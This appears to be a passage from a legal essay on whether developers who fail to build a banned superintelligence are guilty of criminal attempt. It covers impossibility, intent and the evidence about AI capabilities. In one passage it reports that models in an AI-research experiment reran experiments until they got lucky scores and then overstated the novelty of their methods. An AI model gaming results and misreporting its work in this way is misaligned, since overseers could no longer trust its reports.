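In *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), George Fletcher tests motive by asking whether the defendant would have acted differently if they had known the truth. This test distinguishes Jaffe from the killer with an empty gun. A seems to be in the killer's position, because its leaders wanted a superintelligence.

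Unlike the killer's lawyers, A's lawyers could argue that their client would have gone ahead even knowing the method would fail, because the run produced a capable ordinary model that A could sell. To test this, the court would need to look at what A spent. A company that only wanted a coding assistant might have stopped at a tenth of the cost, which would suggest that A spent the rest in the hope of superintelligence.

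R.A. Duff, in *Criminal Attempts* (1996), compares attempts to attacks. A failed attack is still an attack, but a plan with no real connection to the world is not one. This view would excuse someone who sticks pins in a doll, and probably Developer C, who typed a prompt into a laptop chatbot. It would help A much less, because A's method did make AI systems more capable and may have failed only at the last and hardest part.

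Levy's proposal would not help A either, because it would restore the defense only for legal impossibility. He argues that people need fair warning of what is illegal, and that clear laws let them plan their lives and limit the discretion of police, prosecutors and courts. A had fair warning, because the ban described exactly what A's leaders were trying to do.

### Judging developers by what they believed

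The case for convicting A starts from the principle that courts should treat similar people alike. The English Law Commission compared a would-be murderer who uses too weak a poison with one who uses a harmless liquid. In a passage Hasnas quotes, the commissioners objected that if the law convicts only the first, a court has to decide "how weak the mixture has to be before it becomes innocent". A court would have the same trouble with training runs. A run might have a tenth, a thousandth or a millionth of the computing power it needed, and there is no obvious point on that scale at which to stop convicting.

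Objectivists can answer that the law often draws lines on a continuous scale, as it does with speed limits. But unlike drivers, who can read the speed limit, A's leaders could not have known which side of the line they were on, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would require.

By 1986 this side of the debate was winning. That year Ira Robbins published *Attempting the Impossible: The Emerging Consensus*, in which he favored an approach centered on the defendant's state of mind. Under that approach, the distinction between factual and hybrid legal impossibility no longer matters.

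Gideon Yaffe's *Attempts* (2010) gives the position a philosophical basis. Yaffe argues that if the state may legitimately forbid an act, it may also forbid trying to do it. Someone who tries to commit a crime is guided by an intention that commits them to every part of it, and someone who succeeds has the same commitment. A's leaders were committed to producing a superintelligence and directed the run toward it, so on Yaffe's account they tried, however hopeless their method was.

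This argument is convincing for murder, since intending to kill someone is wrong whatever happens next. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because the reason to forbid building it is that the result could be disastrous, not that building an AI system is wrong in itself. A's leaders may have sincerely expected their superintelligence to be safe and to cure diseases.

That possibility is awkward for anyone who judges A entirely by its beliefs. For Alexander and Ferzan, people are culpable when they choose to impose what they believe to be a risk on others without a good enough reason. On this view, A's culpability depends on how much danger its leaders thought they were creating, even if its method could not work. Leaders who saw almost no danger would be culpable for little beyond defying the law. The Model Penal Code avoids this result because it uses the defendant's beliefs only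 to decide whether there was an attempt at the crime, so a belief that the crime would turn out well is irrelevant.

Alexander and Ferzan also think liability should begin later than it does under the Code, only after a person has given up control over the risk, as someone does by firing a gun. While A's staff can still switch off the run, its leaders have not reached that point. A legislature worried about superintelligence would probably reject this rule, because by the time A had lost control it might be too late to do anything.

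### Countries where the method has to be capable of working

The German and Swiss rules excuse people for hopeless attempts only if their mistakes were foolish. The rules in Austria, Italy, Spain and Japan depend more on the attempt itself, so A's leaders could benefit from them even if their mistake was not foolish.

Section 15(3) of the Austrian Criminal Code exempts an attempt from punishment if the crime could not have been completed under any circumstances, because of the kind of act or the kind of object involved. (It also covers defendants who lack a personal quality that the crime requires, such as being a public official.) Austria's Supreme Court sets aside the details of the particular case and asks whether anyone could ever commit the crime in that way.

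Under this rule, A would lose if its run was too small, because a larger run of the same kind would have worked. If current methods fail at any scale, A has a defense, even though its leaders, its investors and half the researchers in the field believed otherwise. Some Austrian scholars would instead ask how the act would have looked to an informed observer at the time. A would then again have to show that people could have known the methods would fail.

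Article 49(2) of the Italian Penal Code rules out punishment when the harmful or dangerous event is impossible because the act was unsuitable or the object did not exist. Article 56 limits attempts to acts that are suitable for committing the crime and clearly directed at it. Italian courts generally judge suitability as of the time of the act, and they apply article 49 only when the means were inherently useless. A small run would not meet that standard. A might have a defense if the method fails at every scale, but would have difficulty establishing it if success had looked possible when the run began.

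In Italy, a judge who acquits someone under article 49 can still order a security measure, such as supervision, if that person is a danger to society. This answers much of the drafters' worry about letting dangerous people go, because the court can restrain them without treating their conduct as harmful.

Spain's previous criminal code expressly punished impossible attempts. The 1995 code dropped that provision and defined an attempt as carrying out acts that "objectively" should produce the result. Some scholars concluded that impossible attempts were no longer crimes. The Supreme Court has read the change more narrowly, holding that an attempt is still punishable if the plan, judged objectively and as of the time, was rationally capable of succeeding. Under that test, A would probably be guilty as long as informed people disagreed about whether its method could work, and C would be acquitted.

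Japan's Penal Code has no provision on impossible attempts, so the courts developed the doctrine themselves. In 1917 Japan's highest court held that trying to kill a man by feeding him sulfur was not attempted murder, because sulfur could not kill him. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for attempted murder by injecting air into a woman's veins. The amount was below the usual lethal dose, but the judges thought it might have killed her, depending on her health.

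Two Japanese drug cases come even closer to A's situation. In 1960 the Supreme Court considered defendants who had tried to make an illegal stimulant from the right raw material but had used too little of another chemical. Two or three times as much would have worked, so the court held that they were guilty of an attempt. Two years later the Tokyo High Court considered defendants whose raw material was not genuine. No quantity of it would have produced the drug, and the court treated the attempt as impossible.

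A Japanese court that followed these cases would find A guilty if it needed more computing power and innocent if it needed a different method. American judges, by contrast, have upheld convictions over fake drug ingredients. Many Japanese scholars prefer a test based on what an ordinary person could have recognized at the time, plus any special knowledge the defendant had. That test would be worse for A, since an ordinary person could easily have thought the run might work.

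Scientific uncertainty helped the prosecution in the American HIV cases. It may help A in countries where the rule depends on whether the method could really have worked, because a court with serious doubts about that might have to acquit.

### Research that fails and research that helps others

Two arguments for liability are stronger in research than in most other crimes.

A developer who fails may try something else. The English commissioners worried that people who go unpunished after a failed attempt "may be encouraged to do better at the next opportunity". A laboratory learns far more from a failed training run than a pickpocket learns from an empty pocket, because it can see which abilities improved and which did not.

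This is a good reason to watch A closely, but a weaker reason to punish it for the first run. The next attempt would also be a crime, and the police could stop it. Some laboratories would respond to failure by abandoning superintelligence and selling the model they had. Weigend's doubts about predicting individual behavior also apply to companies, probably more strongly, because a change of management can alter a company's aims in a week.

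The other argument is that A's work could help someone else succeed. A might publish its results, or its engineers might take what they know to a competitor. Even a clear failure could be useful, because other developers would learn not to waste money on the same idea. Unlike an attempt to pick an empty pocket, which does not help other thieves in this way, a run that could never have produced a superintelligence might therefore make one more likely.

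If this is right, the objectivist argument fails by its own standard, because A's run was dangerous even with all the facts known, although the danger came from other people's projects. A could avoid this conclusion by showing that no method could produce superintelligence, since its results could not then have helped anyone else to build it. A could also argue that its failure led competitors to try the same unworkable method and so delayed them.

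But the help that A gives to others does not depend on what A's leaders intended. B's identical run produced identical results, and B's engineers can change jobs too. A university group that published a better training technique, with no interest in superintelligence, might help others more than either A or B. This danger is a reason to regulate powerful research in general, but it does not explain why A's leaders should go to prison and the university researchers should not.

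Punishing research that could not have succeeded also has drawbacks. A's failed run produced a capable ordinary model, which might be useful in medicine or engineering. Enker accepts that a legislature may sometimes ban a harmless act because it looks too much like a harmful one. His example is a harmless powder that people could mistake for heroin. He thinks such a ban is reasonable when there is no strong reason to allow the harmless act, and he wants legislatures to decide this separately for each crime. Large training runs have many legitimate uses, so they are poor candidates for such a ban unless the danger is serious.

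The threat of prosecution would also affect laboratories that are not trying to build a superintelligence. Enker distinguishes investigations that start with a crime and look for the culprit from those that start with a suspect and look for a crime. If A's run looks like everyone else's, investigators would have to start with a company and search its messages for evidence of an ambition to build a superintelligence. They might choose a company because its founder is unpopular.

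A's leaders are easy to convict because they told investors and staff what they hoped to build. If the law relied on such statements, a sensible lawyer would advise every laboratory to stop making them, and to stop asking its researchers for written forecasts of what the next model might be able to do. Companies would write less down, and regulators would know less about which projects were dangerous, including the ones that could work.

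## Whether superintelligence is out of reach of current methods

Every verdict on Developer A so far rests on the assumption that its training run could not have succeeded. At trial, A's lawyers would have to support that assumption with evidence. They could claim that no method can produce a superintelligence, that current methods cannot do so at any scale, or only that this run was too small, and each claim would need different evidence. As of December 2026, nobody has established either of the two broader claims, and the year's results have made both harder to defend.

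### A theorem about learning from human data

A mathematical proof would be A's best evidence, because it would cover runs that nobody has tried. The best-known attempt is van Rooij, Guest and colleagues' *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). It concludes that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

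A problem is intractable if the computing it requires grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. Extra hardware barely helps. For example, if each additional unit of size doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units.

The proof concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples of situations that people faced, each paired with what the person did. She has to find a computer program, below some maximum length, that responds to new situations as a person might. The standard is very low, since the program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If a situation allows 1,000 responses and ten of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeded slightly more often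 would pass. Van Rooij and her colleagues reasoned that real engineers work under worse conditions than Dr. Ingenia, so their task must be at least as hard as hers.

To show that even Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, they linked it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a computer receives examples, each an input labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer must work out which is true, and an earlier result had shown that this is intractable. A machine that could do her task could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because one could give it the examples and check whether the program it found beat a coin toss. So her task must be intractable too.

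Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in this argument. The informal description has Dr. Ingenia learning from examples of human behavior, but the proof lets the examples follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no machine can efficiently learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A cryptographic scrambling function, for instance, produces outputs that no practical learner can predict. Nobody has shown that human behavior is one of the unlearnable patterns, and it is much more structured than the output of a scrambling function. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes that people look at have regularities.

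Guerzhoy's simplest demonstration applies the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to human thought, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behavior. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies that make real learning systems better suited to some kinds of data than others. Guerzhoy leaves open whether a repair is possible and does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable.

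Even a repaired theorem might not help A much, because it concerns imitating people, while the model offense concerns outperforming them. A chess program can beat every human player without playing like one, and reinforcement learning rewards a high score whether or not a person would have achieved it the same way.

### An argument against every machine

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broader claim that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. They argue that human intelligence comes from a living organism in a constantly changing environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. On their account, computers cannot reproduce what the organism does because they can only run mathematical models.

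The formal part of their argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching a single case for long enough shows you the average across all cases. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across a very large number of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing goes broke. Machine learning relies on new data resembling the training data. If human life is non-ergodic, they say, good performance in the past does not guarantee good performance in new situations.

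The last step is weak because a system can perform well without a guarantee, as people do all the time. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds to new situations in a way no obtainable model could capture, but that is the point in dispute.

They have a better answer to the claim that a computer could simply simulate a brain, which is that nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles. However, a developer who trains a neural network is not trying to copy a brain particle by particle. They concede that flaws in the tests used to measure AI do not prove their thesis.

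A court would hear that few AI researchers think superintelligence is impossible. In a 2023 survey, almost 3,000 of them collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

### Doubts about scaling in 2025

A's lawyers would do better to argue that some method may work but that scaling current ones will not. In March 2025 this was the majority view in at least one prominent survey of researchers, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, conducted for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually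 means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so respondents would presumably have been even more doubtful that scaling could produce it.

Two of the field's best-known scientists had similar doubts. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models could not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Both men were trying to build very capable AI by other methods, so their views would give little support to a lawyer arguing that no method could produce superintelligence.

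These opinions are limited evidence of impossibility. "Unlikely" does not mean impossible, and a developer can attempt something unlikely. The respondents were also judging the approaches they knew in early 2025, and laboratories change their techniques every few months, so A's lawyers would have to show that the doubts applied to the methods A actually used.

### The results of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than those already known. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November,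 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

These proofs count against the claim that machines can only recombine what they have seen. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of text that were not in their training data. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a closed system with fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a business.

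The proofs also illustrate that a general hardness result is weak evidence about a particular case. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) set out an argument that discovering proofs is provably hard for computers, but noted that the argument concerned a problem with infinitely many instances. AI then solved two of the most famous instances.

Still, mathematics is an unusually favorable domain because a computer can check a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a clear score to improve. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach. And mathematics is only one of many domains that count under the model offense. Results in everyday office work are more mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its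 employees.

If A claimed only that its run was too small, the relevant evidence would be trends in what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds for the best-known model of 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase in about four years. An expert witness could extend a trend like this to estimate how far short of superintelligence A's run would have fallen.

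The estimate would not be very reliable, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to superintelligence, or whether any length does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (November 2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has become more difficult as models improve.

### Models that help to build their successors

Even if training a bigger network could never produce a superintelligence directly, A's model might become good enough at AI research to discover a method that could. Current methods would then lead to superintelligence indirectly. A prosecutor could accept everything the 2025 skeptics said about scaling and still argue that A's project might have succeeded this way.

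METR published the most detailed evidence on this in November 2026. Its team studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, examined internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

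The twofold figure is quite uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Tasks with clear right answers may also be a poor guide to messier work.

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had come to a different conclusion about Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's AI research, and said that humans remained involved even where AI had automated some components. But according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. A's lawyers would quote the October report and prosecutors would quote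 Kavukcuoglu, but the two positions may be compatible, because AI could improve a model's quality without making the whole research process much faster.

Speeding up human researchers is also different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of specialized chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, unknown to the models, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance.

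Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, then overstated how novel their methods were. This matters for A because a laboratory that trusted such write-ups could wrongly conclude that it had succeeded. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

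So the indirect route had not produced an automated AI researcher by late 2026. But one experiment is not evidence of a permanent limit, and Owen and Bye themselves called recent progress "exceptionally fast".

### Forecasts of different milestones

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed earlier that year gave much later dates. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

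Legg and the panel forecast different things. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. The panel's forecast is about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The first could arrive in 2027 and the second decades later if a few occupations turn out to be very hard to master.

I would be surprised if the definitions explained the whole gap, though.

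The panel answered in April and May, before the Riemann and Unique Games proofs. Legg works for a company trying to build AGI.

The panel's milestone is much closer to the model offense, which requires a system to exceed human performance in nearly all domains. A's lawyers would therefore prefer it, but the panel's forecasts do not support a claim of impossibility. The panelists assumed that the milestone would come this century, and the dates they gave do not indicate which method will reach it. A forecast of 2050 is compatible with another 24 years of scaling or an invention nobody has thought of yet.

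### When the statute sets a lower bar

The word "superintelligence" in a statute means whatever the legislature defines it to mean. The two bills have their own definitions, which differ from the one in the model offense. So even if current methods never produce AI that exceeds people in nearly all domains, they might still produce something that a particular ban forbids.

If a legislature banned superintelligence and defined it as AI that outperforms the best human experts in mathematics and computer programming, a developer could hardly claim, after the proofs of 2026, that current methods have no chance of meeting that standard. A ban might instead cover AI that outperforms most professionals at most desk jobs. The tests at Epoch AI suggest that models had not met that standard by November 2026, but the claim that they never will is much harder to defend than the same claim about nearly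 all domains.

A lower bar would also make much of A's expert evidence irrelevant. Landgrebe and Smith argue against general intelligence, and the 76% in the 2025 survey were doubtful about AGI. Neither claim rules out a system that excels at a list of specified tasks.

A could even end up worse off than if it had been convicted of an attempt. Its run produced a capable but ordinary model, which counts as a failure under the model offense. But if the definition of superintelligence were low enough, the same model might qualify, and A would then have committed the completed offense.

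### Experts, secrets and the burden of proof

In England and most American states, a judge might not let the jury hear most of this evidence. If impossibility is no defense, whether the run could have worked is relevant to guilt only as evidence of what A's leaders believed. The evidence would matter more at sentencing under a provision like section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code, or in countries such as Austria and Japan, where the method's real capability can decide the case.

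If the evidence is relevant, the judge must decide which experts may testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, the technique's error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. A claim that a run of a certain size would fail does fairly well on these criteria, because an expert can compare predictions with the results of smaller runs. A claim that every possible run would fail does badly, because nobody can test it and it has no known error rate. Peer review is also an unreliable check on such claims. Van Rooij and her colleagues published their proof in a peer-reviewed journal, but Guerzhoy found a gap in it.

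The best evidence is inside the companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. The private record can also differ from the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor.

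A court could order A to hand over its forecasts and test results. Getting the same material from A's competitors would be harder, and the competitors would ask the judge to keep it secret. Many of the people best able to interpret this material work for A or a competitor, so the jury would have reason to question their motives.

Because the evidence is divided, the result could depend on who has the burden of proof. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If one element were that the method could have worked, they would probably fail, because no expert could honestly rule out the skeptics' view. But a legislature can make impossibility a defense that the defendant has to prove. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the Supreme Court accepted that a defendant who claimed duress had to show it was more likely than not. If A had the same burden, it would need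 to persuade a jury that current methods probably could not produce superintelligence at any scale. The 2025 survey would help A, although the share of researchers who think something is unlikely is not the probability that it is impossible.

### What people knew when the run began

A trial might take place years after the run, and the evidence keeps changing. If A started its run in April 2025, its lawyers could point to a survey published the month before in which most respondents doubted that scaling would work. If A started in December 2026, prosecutors could point to the Riemann proof and METR's findings at Anthropic. Where the legal test is how dangerous the run looked at the time, courts could treat identical runs differently depending on when they started.

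Jurors would struggle to ignore what happened next. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know did. A jury that knows A's run failed may therefore overestimate how obvious the failure was beforehand. If another laboratory had meanwhile succeeded by scaling, the jury might instead think A had come closer to success than it had.

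Documents written before the run are the best protection against this. They might include A's predictions of how the model would perform, the results of smaller test runs, and any objections from its engineers. A court that instead judges whether the method could really have worked has no reason to exclude later discoveries, but it must reach a verdict before the science is settled. If an American jury acquitted A because current methods seemed incapable of producing superintelligence, and someone used those methods to build it two years later, the rule against double jeopardy would prevent prosecutors from retrying A for the same attempt.

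## Whether a developer who doubts success intends the crime

Doubts about scaling could also support a defense based on intent. A developer who cannot prove that its run was bound to fail might still argue that its leaders never expected success, and so were not trying to build a superintelligence. An attempt requires intent even in places that have abolished the impossibility defense, so this argument may still work there.

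### The same doubts in two defenses

Whether the method could have worked is a separate question from whether the developer intended the crime. The 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI is some evidence that the method could not have worked, even if nobody at the company had read it. The survey helps show a lack of intent only if the company's leaders shared those doubts, or if it makes them more believable when they say they did. A private memo predicting failure could be central to a defense based on intent, though it is weak evidence about the method.

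A jury can reject an impossibility defense and still accept that the defendant lacked intent. Under New Jersey's model jury charge on attempt, impossibility is not a defense, but to convict someone of attempting a crime that requires a particular result, jurors must still find that the defendant had the purpose of causing that result.

Under the Model Penal Code, courts judge defendants on the facts as the defendants believed them to be. This rule defeats Developer A's impossibility defense but could help a developer who did not believe its method would produce superintelligence. If its leaders were certain that a run like A's would produce an ordinary model, they believed they were only taking a step toward one. Section 2.04 also makes a mistake a defense if the mistake rules out the required purpose, and its text does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

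The drafters' reason for abolishing the impossibility defense also depends on intent. Levy quotes their comment that, in the cases that troubled them, the defendant's "criminal purpose has been clearly demonstrated". That reason does not apply if prosecutors cannot prove the purpose.

### Purpose, near-certainty and recklessness

The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) ranks intention as the most blameworthy of three states of mind, followed by recklessness and then negligence. The Model Penal Code divides intention into purpose and knowledge. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

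To be guilty of an attempt, a defendant must normally have aimed at the crime's result or been nearly certain that it would follow. English law accepts either. The Law Commission's 2009 report *Conspiracy and Attempts* explained that a jury may infer intent if the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. It gave the example of someone who plants a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane. The bomber does not want the passengers to die but knows that they almost certainly will, and the Commission thought it would be quite wrong for him to escape a charge of attempted murder because the bomb failed to go off.

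By the same reasoning, a laboratory that wanted only a coding assistant, but was virtually certain that its training run would also produce a superintelligence, could be guilty of an attempt. Developer B's leaders put the chance of superintelligence at 5%, so prosecutors would have to prove that producing one was their purpose.

Recklessness about the result is not enough for attempt. In *R v Millard and Vernon* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that recklessness could not support a charge of attempted criminal damage (LCCSA, *R v Millard & Vernon* (1986)). The rule applies even when the completed offense requires less than intent to cause the result. In England, someone who means only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report 7* (2017) calls this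 stricter requirement for attempt "mens rea elevation" (mens rea means a guilty state of mind). So even if a court read the model offense to cover someone who recklessly developed a superintelligence, a reckless developer who failed would not be guilty of attempt.

One explanation for requiring intent is that "attempt" means trying, and nobody tries to be careless. But *§ 27.05 Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts*, a section of Dressler's treatise, points out that legislators could simply rename the crime if the word were the only obstacle. Defenders of the requirement sometimes argue that people who intend harm are more dangerous. The US Supreme Court gave a different reason in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), which the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* quotes. In crimes such as attempt, a heightened mental state "separates criminality itself from otherwise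 innocuous behavior".

The argument from dangerousness is weak for large training runs. If a run has a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence, the chance is the same whether the leaders want one or merely tolerate the risk. *Bailey*'s reason fits these runs much better, because under the model offense a large training run is legal unless its purpose makes it an attempt.

### Khan, the petrol bomb and the scrap dealers

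English courts have sometimes accepted recklessness about a circumstance of the crime, as opposed to its result, as enough for an attempt. *R v Khan* (1990) concerned attempted rape. At the time, a man committed rape if he had intercourse with a woman who did not consent and he knew this or was reckless about it. Khan argued that a man attempted rape only if he intended to have intercourse without consent. Lord Justice Russell answered that the attempt "relates to the physical activity" (reprinted in *Ah-Chong v R*, Supreme Court of New Zealand, 2015). The defendant had to intend intercourse, but recklessness about consent was enough, as it was for the completed crime. Russell added that nobody can attempt a crime that involves only recklessness, such as causing death by reckless driving.

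The Court of Appeal extended this reasoning in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 3 of 1992)*. According to LawTeacher's *Attorney General's Reference No. 3 of 1992* (2019), men in a moving car threw a petrol bomb toward a parked car with four people in it and two more standing nearby, but it hit a wall. The trial judge acquitted the men of attempted aggravated arson because prosecutors had not shown an intent to endanger life. The appeal court disagreed. It held that the men had to intend "the missing physical element" of the crime, damage to property, but could be reckless about endangering life.

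*R v Pace and Rogers* (2014) reached the opposite conclusion. Undercover police officers offered to sell two men at a scrapyard scrap metal that was supposedly stolen but was not. The men were suspicious about where it came from but accepted it. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed offense of dealing with criminal property, but the Court of Appeal held that it was not enough for an attempt. Lord Justice Davis wrote that intent to commit an offense means "an intent to commit all elements of the offence".

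The court in *Pace* distinguished *Khan* partly because the scrap dealers could not have committed the full crime. The Supreme Court of New Zealand thought that this impossibility "seems to have been the decisive feature in the case". The UK Parliament had abolished the impossibility defense 33 years before *Pace*, but impossibility still helped the dealers through the rules on intent. *Pace and Rogers and the Mens Rea of Criminal Attempt* (Child and Hunt, 2014) welcomes the result and argues that *Khan* should be overruled, while other commentators criticized *Pace*. The Law Commission had favored the rule in *Khan* five years before *Pace* was decided.

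A prosecutor could try to use *Khan* against B by dividing the model offense into an act (developing an AI system) and a circumstance (that the system exceeds human performance). B's leaders intended to develop an AI system, and because they saw a 5% chance that it would exceed human performance, they were arguably reckless about that circumstance.

The division is unconvincing because a model's abilities result from training it, whereas the woman's lack of consent in *Khan* did not result from the intercourse. The superintelligence is the missing physical element, so even under the 1992 decision B would have to intend it. If a court treated ability as a circumstance, B could still rely on *Pace*, because B's run, like the attempt in that case, could not have succeeded.

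These cases would matter more if a ban contained a true circumstance, such as the lack of a license. A laboratory might intend to build a superintelligence while merely suspecting that its license had expired. If recklessness about the license were enough for the completed offense, it would be enough for an attempt under *Khan* but not under *Pace*. The Model Penal Code's definition of purpose is easier for prosecutors to satisfy, because the defendant need only be someone who "believes or hopes" that the circumstance exists.

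### Intending something that will probably fail

B's lawyers might argue that nobody can intend what they expect not to happen. Philosophers disagree about this. J. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), treats an intention as a kind of belief, roughly an expectation that you will do something, which helps cause you to do it. On that view, B's leaders did not intend to produce a superintelligence, because they did not expect to.

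In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone can intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while doubting that they will remember. But plans have to fit a person's beliefs, so it is irrational to intend something while believing that it will not happen.

Bratman also describes someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. It would be irrational to intend to hit both, and there is no reason to say the player intends to hit one rather than the other. Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither, though the player is trying to hit each and, if successful with one, would have hit it intentionally. So B's leaders might have been trying to produce a superintelligence even if, in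 Bratman's sense, they did not intend to.

In *Impossible Doings* (1992), Kirk Ludwig holds that a person can intend to do something they believe is impossible, and so rejects the idea that intending requires believing there is some chance of success.

A sniper fires at a man more than a mile away because he wants him dead. He thinks he has one chance in twenty of hitting him, the same as B's estimate. Few people would doubt that he is trying to kill, and if the shot killed the man, it would be murder. A hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing there is one chance in twenty of hitting a hiker behind it, is reckless about the hiker but isn't trying to hit him. The odds are the same in both cases, so they can't be what separates intent from recklessness.

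Yaffe holds that a person trying to carry out a crime is guided by an intention that commits them to every part of it. This account fits the sniper well. The sniper allows for the wind and waits for a clear view because he is committed to hitting the man, however poor the odds. Velleman could still object that the sniper has only a goal and not an intention.

Criminal law can mostly avoid this dispute, because a "conscious object" is a goal, and people often pursue goals they are unlikely to reach. One English definition of intent, from *R v Mohan* (1975), is a decision to bring about a result "in so far as it lies within" the defendant's power, with no mention of the chance of success. The Law Commission also opposed a defense for people with no reasonable prospect of committing the crime, partly because it did not want would-be murderers to go free by proving that they were bad shots.

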